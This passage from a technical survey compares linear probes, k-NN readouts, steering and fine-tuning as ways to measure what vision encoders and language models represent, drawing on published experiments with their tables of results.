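In the earlier example with one useful axis and 400 noise axes, a linear probe recovers the useful factor perfectly, but that factor explains only 1/401 of the features' variance. In the simulation at width 1,024, all the networks had a forward R² of 1.000. Reverse R² was 0.99 for networks trained with a weight penalty, 0.78 for those trained without one, and about 0.2 for untrained ones. The penalty discourages large readout weights, which probably leads the network to learn features whose variance is explained more by the factors.

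Reverse R² has a ceiling. A linear function of r factors can span at most r dimensions, so it can't explain more variance than the r largest principal directions contain. Dividing reverse R² by this ceiling makes encoders easier to compare.

Spectral concentration tests whether the factors occupy those leading directions. It is computed by rescaling the top r directions to equal variance, then averaging the share of each direction's variance that a linear function of the factors explains. The last test, transfer, fits a probe under one condition and applies it under another.

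To test real encoders, Kutluozen and colleagues drew cartoon scenes of four people and two animals in two styles, underwater and Wild West, with 10,000 images in each style. The factors were the figures' 12 position coordinates. The table compares six pre-trained vision transformers with untrained copies, giving the trained score first. Transfer is the correlation between predicted and true positions when a probe fitted on one style is tested on the other.

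| Encoder | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
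| DINOv2, base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT, base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP, base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Training made a large difference to reverse R² and spectral concentration in all six networks. It clearly improved transfer in five, but CLIP's untrained copy transferred almost as well as CLIP itself. Even so, the positions took up at most 38% of the variance they could have.

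The forward comparison depends heavily on how the probe's penalty is tuned. With one fixed penalty for every probe, the untrained copy of DINOv3 base scored 0.33. Its features had much less variance than the trained encoder's, so the same penalty restricted its probe more. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation doubled its score to 0.66, while the trained encoder's score rose only from 0.88 to 0.91.

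In the raw-input control, a linear probe on the images, shrunk to 32 pixels on each side, reached a forward R² of 0.995. The pixels also reached 42% of their reverse ceiling. Both values were higher than those of all six encoders, so high values on these measures don't show that training produced anything. In simple drawings, position already accounts for much of the variation between images.

On 3D Shapes, a set of pictures of single objects, DINOv3 base and its untrained copy both had a forward R² of 0.96, but reverse R² was 0.11 for the trained encoder and 0.67 for the untrained one. The difference in reverse R² changed sign when Kutluozen and colleagues encoded the factors differently. On photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, where simple pixel differences matter less, trained encoders reached 28% to 36% of their ceiling and untrained ones 7% to 11%.

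A low reverse R² doesn't show that training failed either, because a general-purpose encoder has many other things to represent. Within the DINOv3 family, the larger encoders had lower reverse R² although their forward R² was as good or better. Stretching the features also changes reverse R² without changing the best linear probe. Reverse R² is more useful for predicting whether distance-based readouts such as k-NN will work.

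### When a linear probe misses a linear code

The opposite failure occurs in superposition, where a network represents more on/off properties than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose five properties share two dimensions. Their directions v₁ to v₅ point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and the network adds up the directions of the properties that are on. If at most two are on at once, there are 16 possible combinations, and each lands on a different point. A k-NN readout with enough labels can therefore recover every property perfectly.

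A linear probe can't reliably detect a property when more than one can be on at once. Let v₁, the vector for property 1, be (1, 0). If only one property is ever on, a probe can detect property 1 by checking whether the first coordinate is above 0.65, because v₁ has a first coordinate of 1 and the other properties' vectors have at most 0.31. But when properties 1 and 3 are on together, the first coordinate is only 0.19, so the same probe misses property 1. It also misses property 1 when properties 1 and 4 are on together.

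Refitting doesn't solve the problem, because properties 2 and 5 together give the point (0.62, 0), which lies between points where property 1 is on. If all 16 combinations are equally common, no straight line classifies more than 14 of them correctly.

So a linear probe fails even though the network's code is a sum of directions. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes fail in this way on new combinations of features, and that sparse autoencoders (networks trained to split features into a few active parts) also fail on them.

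### Does the network use it?

If the output head gives no weight to a direction that encodes image brightness, that direction has no effect on the output, but a probe can still recover brightness from it perfectly. Testing whether the network uses this information requires changing the features inside the network and observing what happens to the output.

Liang and colleagues tried two such interventions on three of their language models. The first was activation patching:

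1. Add noise to the input for one shape, and keep the cases where this changes the probe's prediction.
2. Run the noisy input again, but at one layer restore the shape's original features.
3. Count how often the original prediction returns.

Restoring the features at layer 4 brought back the probe's original prediction in 75% to 84% of cases. This shows that these features affect what the probe reads later in the network. The experiment doesn't test whether the model uses the relation to answer, because it measured the probe's predictions rather than the model's.

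The second intervention, steering, did measure the model's own answers, which were far less accurate than the probe's. For two classes a and b, Liang and colleagues calculated the direction from one class average to the other,

d = (μ_b − μ_a) / ‖μ_b − μ_a‖,

and added up to eight times d to the features. If the model read the relation along this direction, its answer should have moved from a to b. At the highest strength, at most 7.0% of answers moved from "no constraint" to "parallel", while random directions achieved up to 8.2%. For the status of the sketch, no answers moved to the target class.

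This is evidence against the idea that one direction controls the answer, but it doesn't prove that the models ignore the relation. The direction was the same for every sketch, but a model could use different directions in different contexts. The push may also have been too weak.

Duplicated information can also hide that the network uses it. Suppose two entries of the feature vector always hold the same value, and the head uses only the first. A probe might put all its weight on the second. Erasing that entry would leave the output unchanged, even though the network depends on the same information in the first.

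An intervention can also change more than its target. In the patching experiment, noise on one shape changed the probe's prediction for an unrelated pair of shapes in about 35% of cases. A large enough intervention can produce features that no real input would, and the network's response to those may have little to do with how it normally works.

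## Why can a readout find answers that a language model gets wrong?

Liang and colleagues also compared their probes with the language models' own answers on the same sketches. Each of the eight models had to choose one of eight labels for the relation between two shapes. The probes reached a macro-F1 of 0.683 to 0.725, while the models' answers reached only 0.028 to 0.344. Text answers differ from a readout in more ways than an ordinary classifier's predictions do, so a poor output head may not be the only cause of this gap.

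An image classifier's head and a linear probe choose between the same classes, but a language model's head chooses among all the tokens in its vocabulary. Only the prompt specifies the question and the form of the answer, so rewording it can change the score. For a probe, labelled examples define the task by showing the possible answers, how common each one is, and where the boundaries between them lie.

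Forced choice removes the first difference. Researchers ignore every token except those that begin a permitted label, and take the one with the highest score. If h is the feature vector at the point where the answer starts, the prediction is the class c with the largest

w_t(c)·h,

where t(c) is the first token of the label for class c and w_t(c) is the head's weight vector for that token. Forced choice is therefore a linear readout too, but its weights come from training on ordinary text, before anyone had chosen the task. A probe's weights come from examples of the task itself, and the probe can read any layer and any position in the text.

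At least three explanations could account for a probe's lead, and more than one can be true at once.

| Explanation | A way to test it | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model has the information but doesn't use it | Apply the readout to layers closer and closer to the output | The readout keeps working while the answers stay wrong |
| The readout learned the task from its labels | Give the same labels to a classifier that doesn't use the model's features | That classifier does about as well |
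| The prompt failed to elicit the answer | Correct for favourite labels, add examples, or train the prompt | The answers get close to the readout |

### The same sketches, with and without labels

Liang and colleagues tested the probe and the forced choice on the same 2,000 pairs of shapes for each model, 250 for each relation. They also corrected the answers for each model's label preferences, which they measured with ten prompts that contained no sketch. On these prompts, Qwen2.5-3B, for example, gave "tangent" a probability of 37% and "parallel" 5%. If a real sketch changed these to 30% and 10%, the uncorrected answer would still be "tangent", even though the sketch had doubled the probability of "parallel".

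| Model | Probe | Forced choice | Forced choice, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 0.714 | 0.028 | 0.152 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.691 | 0.089 | 0.259 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.716 | 0.141 | 0.265 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.709 | 0.257 | 0.298 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.725 | 0.344 | 0.380 |

Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time, so its score reflects a constant answer. A classifier that always gives the same one of eight equally common labels is right 12.5% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.028 because the other seven classes score zero.

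The correction helped every model but left gaps of 0.345 to 0.562. Putting four solved examples in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0.089 to 0.138. So the prompt accounts for part of the gap, but Liang and colleagues tried only one answer format, and another might have worked better.

Several methods were given the same 400 labelled pairs to test the effect of labels. Boosted decision trees that used only the numbers in the sketch, with no language model, scored up to 0.484, higher than the forced-choice score of any of the eight models, even after correction. A method can therefore beat the models' answers with a few hundred labels and none of the models' features, so a probe's lead over those answers is weak evidence about the features. Comparing the probes with the trees is more informative. With the same 400 labels, probes on three of the models scored 0.611 to 0.627, about 0.13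 to 0.15 above the trees, so the features do make the relations easier to learn.

Fine-tuning the same three models with LoRA on these 400 pairs raised the scores of their own answers to between 0.637 and 0.699, slightly above the probes. The models could therefore learn to give the answer in text. But LoRA can also change the features, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, so the improvement may not come only from learning to output information the models already had.

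Their experiment steered the models along the direction that separates the classes, and very few answers moved to the intended label. This is some evidence against the explanation that the models simply lack a route from the information in their representations to their output. For Llama, at least, the steering was strong enough to affect the output, since at an early layer it changed 87.5% of the answers, compared with 32.1% for random directions.

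### Reading an image encoder without labels

A readout that needs no labels can't have learned the task from them. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, used such readouts to test vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models usually combine an image encoder, a language model, and a projector that converts the encoder's features into input for the language model. Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Few Shot Vision Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, note that such models are worse than smaller encoders like CLIP at choosing from a fixed set of labels.

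Fu and colleagues paired each of four encoders with the same language model, Vicuna v1.5. Only the projector had been trained for the combination, so the encoder had the same weights in the readout test and the language model test. In three of the six tasks, the first image has one marked point and the second has four, and the goal is to find which of the four corresponds to the point in the first image. The readout compares the encoder's features at the marked points and picks the most similar one. For the odd-one-out task, it picks the image whose features are least similar to the others'. Only the depth readout needed training, on a separate set of indoor photographs.

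These are the percentage accuracies with DINOv2 as the encoder. In the "blank image" column, the model received the question without the picture.

| Task | Chance | Readout | Text answer | Text answer, blank image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match a point across two views of a scene | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Match parts of similar objects | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Match parts with the same function | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
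| Say which object is closer | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Match the style of a painting | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Find the odd object out | 32.5 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

Removing the picture barely changed most of the text scores, and the mix of answer letters stayed similar. The models seem to have answered largely from a preference for certain letters.

However, the readouts had some advantages over the model. Fu and colleagues gave them the coordinates of the marked points, whereas the model had to find small circles and letters in the picture. People also chose a suitable comparison for each task, which gave the readouts knowledge of the task without labels. The model also received multiple images joined into one, at low resolution. Three other models that accept separate images scored 34.0%, 32.0% and 43.0% on the odd-one-out task, still below the four encoder readouts, which scored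 48.2% to 59.8%. Joining the images therefore can't easily explain the whole gap, although these models also had different encoders.

To test whether a bad prompt caused the wrong answers, Fu and colleagues added up to ten trainable vectors in front of the prompt and trained them on 1,000 examples of each task. The gains were small and mostly came from the first few vectors. This is stronger evidence against a bad prompt as the cause than trying a few other wordings would be, because training can find instructions that nobody would think to write.

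They then applied the readouts to the image features inside the projector and at every layer of the language model. The scores mostly held up, with the clearest drops in the final layer, so the information had reached the language model and was still present in most of its layers. Fine-tuning the language model also helped more on most tasks than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector. In the two-view matching task, about 49% of the original answers would have had to change for each letter to appear as often as it does in the correct answers. Fine-tuning the language model lowered this to 12%, while fine-tuning the encoder left it at 50%. Every part was fine-tuned on the same kind of labelled examples, so labels alone can't explain why fine-tuning the language model helped most.

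*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without any training. It found that the deeper layers often attend to the right part of the image even when the answer is wrong. Masking the image to emphasise those parts improved accuracy in four families of models. These gains can't come from labels, so at least some of the errors occur because the models underuse information they have already located.

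The choice of test also affects which encoder looks best. DINOv2 had the best readout score on five of Fu and colleagues' six tasks but never had the best text score. But many of the text scores are so close to chance that their order is weak evidence about the encoders.

### How much of a measurement comes from the labels?

Shkolnikov (2026) compared text answers with linear probes on a numerical task, estimating how far each finger is bent in a photograph of a hand. The text answers came from two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Gemma 3 4B.

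| Method | Labelled images | Average error | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, plain prompt | 0 | 39.3° | not reported |
| Qwen, examples in the prompt | 3 | 20.0° | not reported |
| Qwen, linear probe | 6,400 | 7.28° | 0.435 |
| Qwen, text after LoRA | 2,000 | 7.45° | 0.299 |
| Gemma, linear probe | 6,400 | 6.59° | 0.505 |
| Gemma, text after LoRA | 2,000 | 6.51° | 0.400 |

The paper's main result is a 3.3-fold gap between the best text answers and the best probe, which had an error of 6.14°. But that probe read a different network, the image encoder SigLIP 2. Within Qwen, the gap is 2.7-fold.

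Even this smaller ratio probably overstates how much the probe gets from the picture. The true angles have a standard deviation of about 5° for the thumb and 13° to 16° for the other fingers. If they roughly follow a bell curve, always answering with each finger's average angle, without looking at the image, would give an error of about 10°, half that of the best prompt. The error of Qwen's probe is 12.7° lower than that of its prompted answers, and around 10° of this difference could therefore come from learning the typical angles, which can be estimated much better from 6,400 labels than from three examples.

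R² avoids this problem because a probe that always predicts the average scores zero. Qwen's 0.435 shows that the probe recovers real information from the image features. Shkolnikov also fitted probes with shuffled labels and with random numbers in place of the features. Both gave strongly negative R², so the labels alone can't produce a positive score on new images.

A model can also have a large error in degrees because it measures differently from the dataset. MediaPipe Hands, a dedicated hand tracker, had an error of 16.3° and an R² of −2.44 on the same images, far worse than a constant answer. Shkolnikov points out that MediaPipe estimates depth from one camera, while the dataset used several. A vision-language model that is only prompted could have a similar mismatch, and fine-tuning would correct it along with any other fault.

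LoRA fine-tuning brought the models' average error close to the probe's, but recovered only 69% of the probe's R² for Qwen and 79% for Gemma. This is because the fine-tuned models still occasionally made very large errors, which R² penalises heavily. Qwen was off by more than 20° in 9.1% of its predictions, and Gemma in 6.4%.

Shkolnikov concludes that the models' features were adequate but that the models lacked training in expressing the angles. Gemma's results by layer complicate this conclusion. In the original model, the probe's R² fell from 0.505 at the first layer to 0.181 at the last one tested. After LoRA fine-tuning, it fell from 0.530 to 0.283. So fine-tuning changed the model's features, mostly in the later layers, as well as its answers.

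However, these late-layer scores may understate how much information reaches the answer. The fine-tuned Gemma's text answers had an R² of 0.400, higher than the probe's R² in the last layer. The probe averaged features over all positions, but the model can carry information from an early layer to the one position where it writes the answer.

### Facts that a model ranks correctly but doesn't produce

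In a question about a fact, the labels used to train a probe need not reveal the answers in the test. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used this to look for "hidden knowledge" in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They asked each model about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They added the correct answer if it was missing, then measured how well different scores ranked the candidates:

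K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer).

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The two correct and four incorrect candidate answers formed eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Scoring each answer by the probability that Gemma would generate it ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs. Asking Gemma whether each answer was correct, and scoring it by the probability of "correct", did so in five. A linear probe on Gemma's features did so in all eight.

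The probe had the highest average K for every model and type of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best score based on the model's outputs, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. The best output-based score always came from asking the model to check an answer. For Llama, this score closed much of the gap between the probe and the probability of generating the answer, so a good part of that gap came from asking the model to produce answers instead of judging them.

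The probe's training labels came from other questions, with filters to keep the tested facts out. It could therefore learn what features usually accompany a correct answer, but not who wrote a particular book. K compares only answers to the same question, so a general tendency to reply "correct", the kind of label preference that affected the sketches, can't lower a model's score. The prompts are a weaker point, because Gekhman and colleagues didn't optimise them and the checking prompt contained no labelled examples, while the probe had 2,000 training questions.

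For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When the correct answer was added to the samples, the probe sometimes ranked it above every incorrect one. This happened in 7.2% of questions by a strict count, which also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%.

The wording of the answers could explain part of this result. The correct answers in the probe's training set matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the incorrect ones were unusual samples from the model. The probe may have learned to score answers higher when they follow the dataset's style, as the added answers do. Adding wrong names from the same dataset would test this.

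When the probe chose only among the sampled answers, its top choice was right 23.7% of the time, a small gain over the most probable answer (22.3%) and the model's normal output (21.2%). Adding the missing correct answers to the samples raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%, but that test is easier for the probe, because it only has to recognise an answer that the model would have had to produce.

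### When the probe and the model answer different questions

*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) described a series of turns in a room and the object visible after each turn. The model had to name the object visible after the last turn, or answer "unknown" if it hadn't faced that way before. Probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B recovered the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers, but the model answered only 48.7% of the questions correctly.

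The difference between these numbers isn't a readout gap, because the probe's task is simpler than the model's. The text states every turn, so a probe can succeed by finding those words. To answer the question, the model must also add up the turns and recall which object was in the resulting direction. A probe for the direction after each turn comes closer to this task, and it was clearly less accurate than the first probe at every layer. Its accuracy rose until about layer 20 of 28 and then fell. Even a perfect score on this probe would leave the last step untested, which is matching the direction to an object.

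Yang and colleagues then identified the attention heads that most affected the answer. Attention heads are small units that move information between positions in the text. Fine-tuning only the top 32 heads raised accuracy to 78.7%, and fine-tuning the whole model raised it to 96.3%. The training questions came from the same generator as the test questions, so the model may have learned the missing step instead of making better use of information it already had.

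Changing how the model answers is more informative here, because it needs no new labels. Qwen3-VL-32B improved from 70.0% to 96.6% when its reasoning mode was switched on, which let it write out intermediate steps. Most of its original errors therefore came from having to answer directly, although the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B improved only from 59.2% to 63.2%. Writing out the steps suits a task that consists of adding up stated turns. But on Shkolnikov's hand photographs, where the model has to get the angles from the image, it raised Qwen's error from 39.3° to 139.3°.

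## Do readouts rank pre-trained networks as fine-tuning does?

A readout used to choose between pre-trained encoders needs to rank them as fine-tuning would, even if its scores are too low. If fine-tuning added ten points to every encoder's accuracy, the best one would still score highest on the readout. The best-known case in which the order seemed to change is that of the masked autoencoder (MAE) in 2021.

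### The dispute over masked autoencoders

*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared MAE, which reconstructs the pixels of hidden patches, with BEiT, which predicts codes for hidden patches, and with DINO and MoCo v3, which match altered copies of an image. The table gives ImageNet accuracies for ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer. *Stare at What You See* (2022) collected the linear scores from the original papers.

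| Encoder | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINO | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.7 | 83.2 |
| MAE | 68.0 | 83.6 |
| BEiT | 56.7 | 83.2 |
| No pre-training | – | 82.3 |

Fine-tuning reverses the linear-probe ranking of DINO, MoCo v3 and MAE. But the linear scores span 21.5 points, while the fine-tuned scores of the pre-trained encoders span only 0.8, so small changes in the fine-tuning recipe could change the fine-tuned ranking. *CODI* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a fine-tuned score of 83.6% for DINO at the same size, which would make it level with MAE.

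The evidence is firmer for larger networks and other tasks. With ViT-L, the next size up, MAE reached 85.9% after fine-tuning and MoCo v3 reached 84.1%. When He and colleagues fine-tuned the same two encoders to detect objects in COCO photographs, MAE scored 53.3 and MoCo v3 scored 49.3.

He and colleagues argue that a linear probe misses features that are strong but not linearly separable. To test this, they fine-tuned only the last few of ViT-L's 24 blocks and froze the rest. Fine-tuning half a block raised MAE's accuracy from 73.5% to 79.1%, and fine-tuning one block raised it to 81.0%. With four or six blocks, accuracy came close to the 84.9% from full fine-tuning. MoCo v3 scored higher than MAE on the linear probe but lower whenever at least one block was fine-tuned, by 2.6 points with four blocks. *Contrastive Masked Autoencoders are Stronger Vision Learners* (2022) reports the same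 reversal for an encoder that combines masking with matching, which trails MoCo v3 on the linear probe but leads it by 3.8 points with one block fine-tuned.

A block of ViT-L has about 12.6 million weights, roughly 12 times as many as the linear probe, so some of MAE's improvement must come from what the block learned from the labels. But MoCo v3 improved less with the same extra weights. The attentive probes described earlier, which leave the encoder frozen, narrowed MAE's gap to DINO to 2.2 points.

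Partial fine-tuning also needs enough labels. *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (2022) found that when labels were scarce, it helped smaller MAE encoders, but the largest, ViT-H, overfitted so badly that its accuracy fell to chance, which left a linear probe as the only workable choice for that model.

He and colleagues also varied MAE's pre-training and concluded that linear and fine-tuned scores are "largely uncorrelated". The clearest example is the decoder, the part of the network that reconstructs the pixels and is discarded after pre-training. Deepening it from one block to eight raised the linear score from 65.5% to 73.5%, but the fine-tuned score only from 84.8% to 84.9%. With a shallow decoder, the encoder's last layers have to do some of the reconstruction, which makes them less useful for recognition. Fine-tuning can adapt those layers for recognition, whereas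 a linear probe uses them as they are.

Across the 19 different settings in the paper's tables, the correlation between linear and fine-tuned accuracy is about 0.5, or about 0.35 without the setting that had the lowest fine-tuned score. "Largely uncorrelated" is therefore somewhat too strong, but linear accuracy is still a poor basis for choosing between versions of MAE.

### Twenty-six encoders, five tests

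Three or four encoders are too few to show how well readout and fine-tuning scores agree in general. Marks and colleagues (2024) compared 26, each a ResNet-50 or a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet without labels. They scored every encoder on ImageNet with a k-NN readout, a linear probe, and fine-tuning on 100%, 10% and 1% of the labels. They then applied k-NN, linear probing and full fine-tuning to eleven other datasets, including ones of birds, of plants and animals, and of ImageNet categories in different visual styles.

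The study compares rankings with Spearman's correlation,

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of encoders and d is the difference between an encoder's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1. With 26 encoders, swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on gives 0.99, while a correlation of 0.85 means that encoders typically move by about four places.

On ImageNet, k-NN and linear probing ranked the networks almost identically once the features were normalised, with a correlation of 0.99. Full fine-tuning had the lowest average correlation with the other tests, at 0.79, compared with 0.90 for linear probing and 0.91 for fine-tuning on 10% of the labels.

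ImageNet linear probes were also the best predictors of rankings on the other datasets, with an average correlation of 0.85 over all three outside tests, followed by k-NN with 0.84. For datasets with new categories, the outside k-NN ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with ImageNet k-NN but only 0.62 with full fine-tuning on ImageNet. All the tests predicted rankings less well when the visual style changed.

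Surprisingly, both readouts, including the linear probe, predicted how networks would rank after fine-tuning on other datasets better than full fine-tuning on ImageNet did. The ranking from full fine-tuning on ImageNet had a correlation of 0.73 with the fine-tuned ranking on datasets with new categories and 0.61 on datasets with new styles. Fine-tuning on 10% of ImageNet's labels was the best predictor.

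Marks and colleagues suggest this is because the other datasets are smaller than ImageNet. Fine-tuning on them takes fewer steps, as it does on a tenth of ImageNet, which leaves less time to correct badly scaled features. Consistent with this, normalising the last features improved MaskFeat's fine-tuned accuracy greatly on small datasets but only slightly on large ones. Another likely reason is the narrow range of fully fine-tuned scores. If most encoders score within a point or two of each other, their order depends heavily on chance and on how well the shared fine-tuning recipe suits each one.

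Scores on one dataset can predict how encoders will rank on another without predicting their accuracies. Suppose three encoders score 76%, 74% and 60% on ImageNet and 50%, 30% and 28% on bird species. The rankings agree perfectly, but the first encoder's lead over the second grows from two points to 20. In the study, accuracies on the bird and wildlife datasets were often much lower than on ImageNet, even where the rankings were similar. Several encoders with almost the same fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet also differed substantially in accuracy after fine-tuning on other data.

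### Is it the training method or the architecture?

He and colleagues attributed low linear but high fine-tuned scores to masked pre-training, whereas Marks and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to architecture. They plotted fine-tuned against linear accuracy for all 26 encoders and fitted a line. The masked encoders gained more from fine-tuning than the line predicts, but so did every other vision transformer. DINO and MoCo v3 provide a more direct test, because both exist as a ResNet-50 and as a ViT-B/16. With both methods, the ResNet was below the line and the transformer above it.

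Architecture also affects the choice between readouts. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) introduced DINO and used it to train both a small vision transformer and a ResNet-50. The transformer beat the ResNet-50 by 14.1 points with k-NN when 1% of ImageNet's labels were available, but its lead with a linear classifier was much smaller.

This is good evidence that comparing older ResNets with newer transformers exaggerates the effect of masking. It doesn't resolve the original dispute, and architecture and masking probably both contribute. In the first table, MAE's linear score was 8.7 to 10.2 points lower than those of DINO and MoCo v3, although all three used ViT-B. The four masked encoders that Marks and colleagues name are all transformers, so their data can't show how a masked ResNet would behave.

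### Other datasets and other tasks

*How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) tested 13 self-supervised encoders on 40 tasks. All were ResNet-50s pre-trained on ImageNet, so architecture can't explain any differences. On 11 classification datasets, the encoders' rankings by average linear-probe accuracy and by average fine-tuned accuracy were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73. DeepCluster-v2 and SwAV were the top two in both. PCL-v1 came last with a linear probe, at 56.7%, but eighth after fine-tuning, at 79.9%.

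Linear accuracy on ImageNet had a rank correlation of 0.89 with average linear accuracy on those datasets and 0.78 with average fine-tuned accuracy. The later results from Marks and colleagues therefore support this study's findings for classification, and they cover twice as many encoders and a second architecture.

Ericsson and colleagues also used prototypes to classify images with few labels, and here the order changed more. Given five types of car and 20 labelled photographs of each, a supervised encoder beat the best self-supervised one, 82.7% to 71.0%. The supervised encoder came fifth with a linear probe on the full dataset, scoring 44.9% against a best of 58.6%, and sixth after fine-tuning. Only the rankings can be compared across these tasks, because the tasks differ in difficulty.

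A supervised encoder's ImageNet score can also mislead because its training used ImageNet's labels. *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (2023) found that ImageNet accuracy poorly predicted supervised encoders' few-label accuracy on other datasets, while ImageNet k-NN accuracy was a good predictor for 32 self-supervised encoders. The best self-supervised encoder scored only 77% on ImageNet, but averaged more than 83% on the few-label tasks and beat every supervised encoder in the study.

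The link is weaker for tasks other than classification. Ericsson and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy correlated less with performance on object detection and on dense prediction, which requires an output for each part of an image. SwAV and DeepCluster-v2, the leaders in classification, did relatively poorly on these tasks.

A year earlier, Resnick, Zhan and Bruna (2019) made the stronger claim, in *Probing the State of the Art*, that encoders with poor linear scores can do well on harder tasks. Their main example was TimeCycle, which learns by tracking patches through video. A linear probe on its features reached 67.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.3% for a probe on an untrained copy. But they report that TimeCycle's features worked well for finding when an action starts and ends in a video.

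That comparison has two weaknesses. The video task used a separate non-linear network on top of the frozen features, so it tested a more powerful readout as well as a different task. TimeCycle also gave that network at least 237,568 features per frame, compared with 2,048 for a ResNet-50, and this difference may explain much of its success.

More recent encoders support the general point without these problems. *DINOv3* (2025) fitted linear probes to the same frozen encoders for ImageNet classification and for labelling every pixel in the ADE20K photographs. The pixel labelling was scored out of 100 by how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones.

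| Encoder | ImageNet | ADE20K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PE-core | 89.3 | 38.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 42.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 55.9 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 88.0 | 53.0 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 49.5 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 42.7 |
| Franca | 84.8 | 46.3 |

The rank correlation between the ImageNet and ADE20K columns is about −0.25. None of the networks were fine-tuned, so the disagreement comes from the tasks and the features they use. ImageNet probes use one vector for the whole image, while ADE20K probes use one for each patch. PE-core also scores low partly because the probe uses its last layer, which isn't its best for tasks like ADE20K.

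A change to DINOv3's training shows how independent ADE20K and ImageNet scores can be. During long training, the network's patch features deteriorated while its whole-image features kept improving. Pulling the similarities between patches back towards those of an earlier version of the network raised the ADE20K score from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet probe accuracy fell slightly, from 88.2% to 88.0%.

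Linear scores also do not reliably predict how well an encoder will work in a vision-language model. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) found that ViT-B had better linear scores than the smaller ViT-S but produced a worse vision-language model. Three larger versions of the MaxViT encoder had much better linear scores than the smallest version, but they also produced worse models overall and were weaker at locating objects.

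There is less evidence outside images. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark of networks trained on DNA sequences, compared linear and non-linear probes on 11 networks. The rankings from the two kinds of probe agreed strongly on 12 of 13 tasks, and on the other the scores were too close to rank reliably. *GENEB* leaves open whether fine-tuning would preserve the order, and lists this as a limitation.

For language models, *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) compares types of fact within a model rather than models. For ten models and 17 types of fact, it measured how linear each type was in the features before fine-tuning and how well the model generalised on it afterwards. The correlation between the two averaged about 0.87. A linear measurement on frozen features can therefore predict which types of fact will benefit from fine-tuning, but this doesn't establish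 that it can predict which models will.

### How fine-tuning can spoil good features

So far, fine-tuned accuracy has been the standard that readouts should predict, but fine-tuning can do worse than a linear probe when the test data differ from the training data. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) use linear networks to explain why.

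Suppose each input has two numbers and the target is their sum, y = x₁ + x₂. The encoder computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the head multiplies it by v. Pre-training has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, which makes the feature perfect, and the new head starts at v = 0. Every training example is at (1, 0), where the target is 1.

A linear probe changes only v, which rises to 1. The network is then right for every input, including ones unlike the training data, such as (0, 1).

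Fine-tuning changes the encoder at the same time. If e = 1 − vb₁ is the current error, a small step of size ε makes these changes:

- v increases by 2εe·b₁
- b₁ increases by 2εe·v
- b₂ stays the same, because x₂ is zero in all the training data

With very small steps, these changes keep b₁² − v² equal to its starting value of 1. Training stops when vb₁ = 1, at b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The model now fits the training examples exactly, but its prediction for (0, 1) is v·b₂ ≈ 0.79 instead of 1. Training stretched the encoder's feature along the axis that appeared in the training examples and left the other axis unchanged, and the head fits only the stretched axis.

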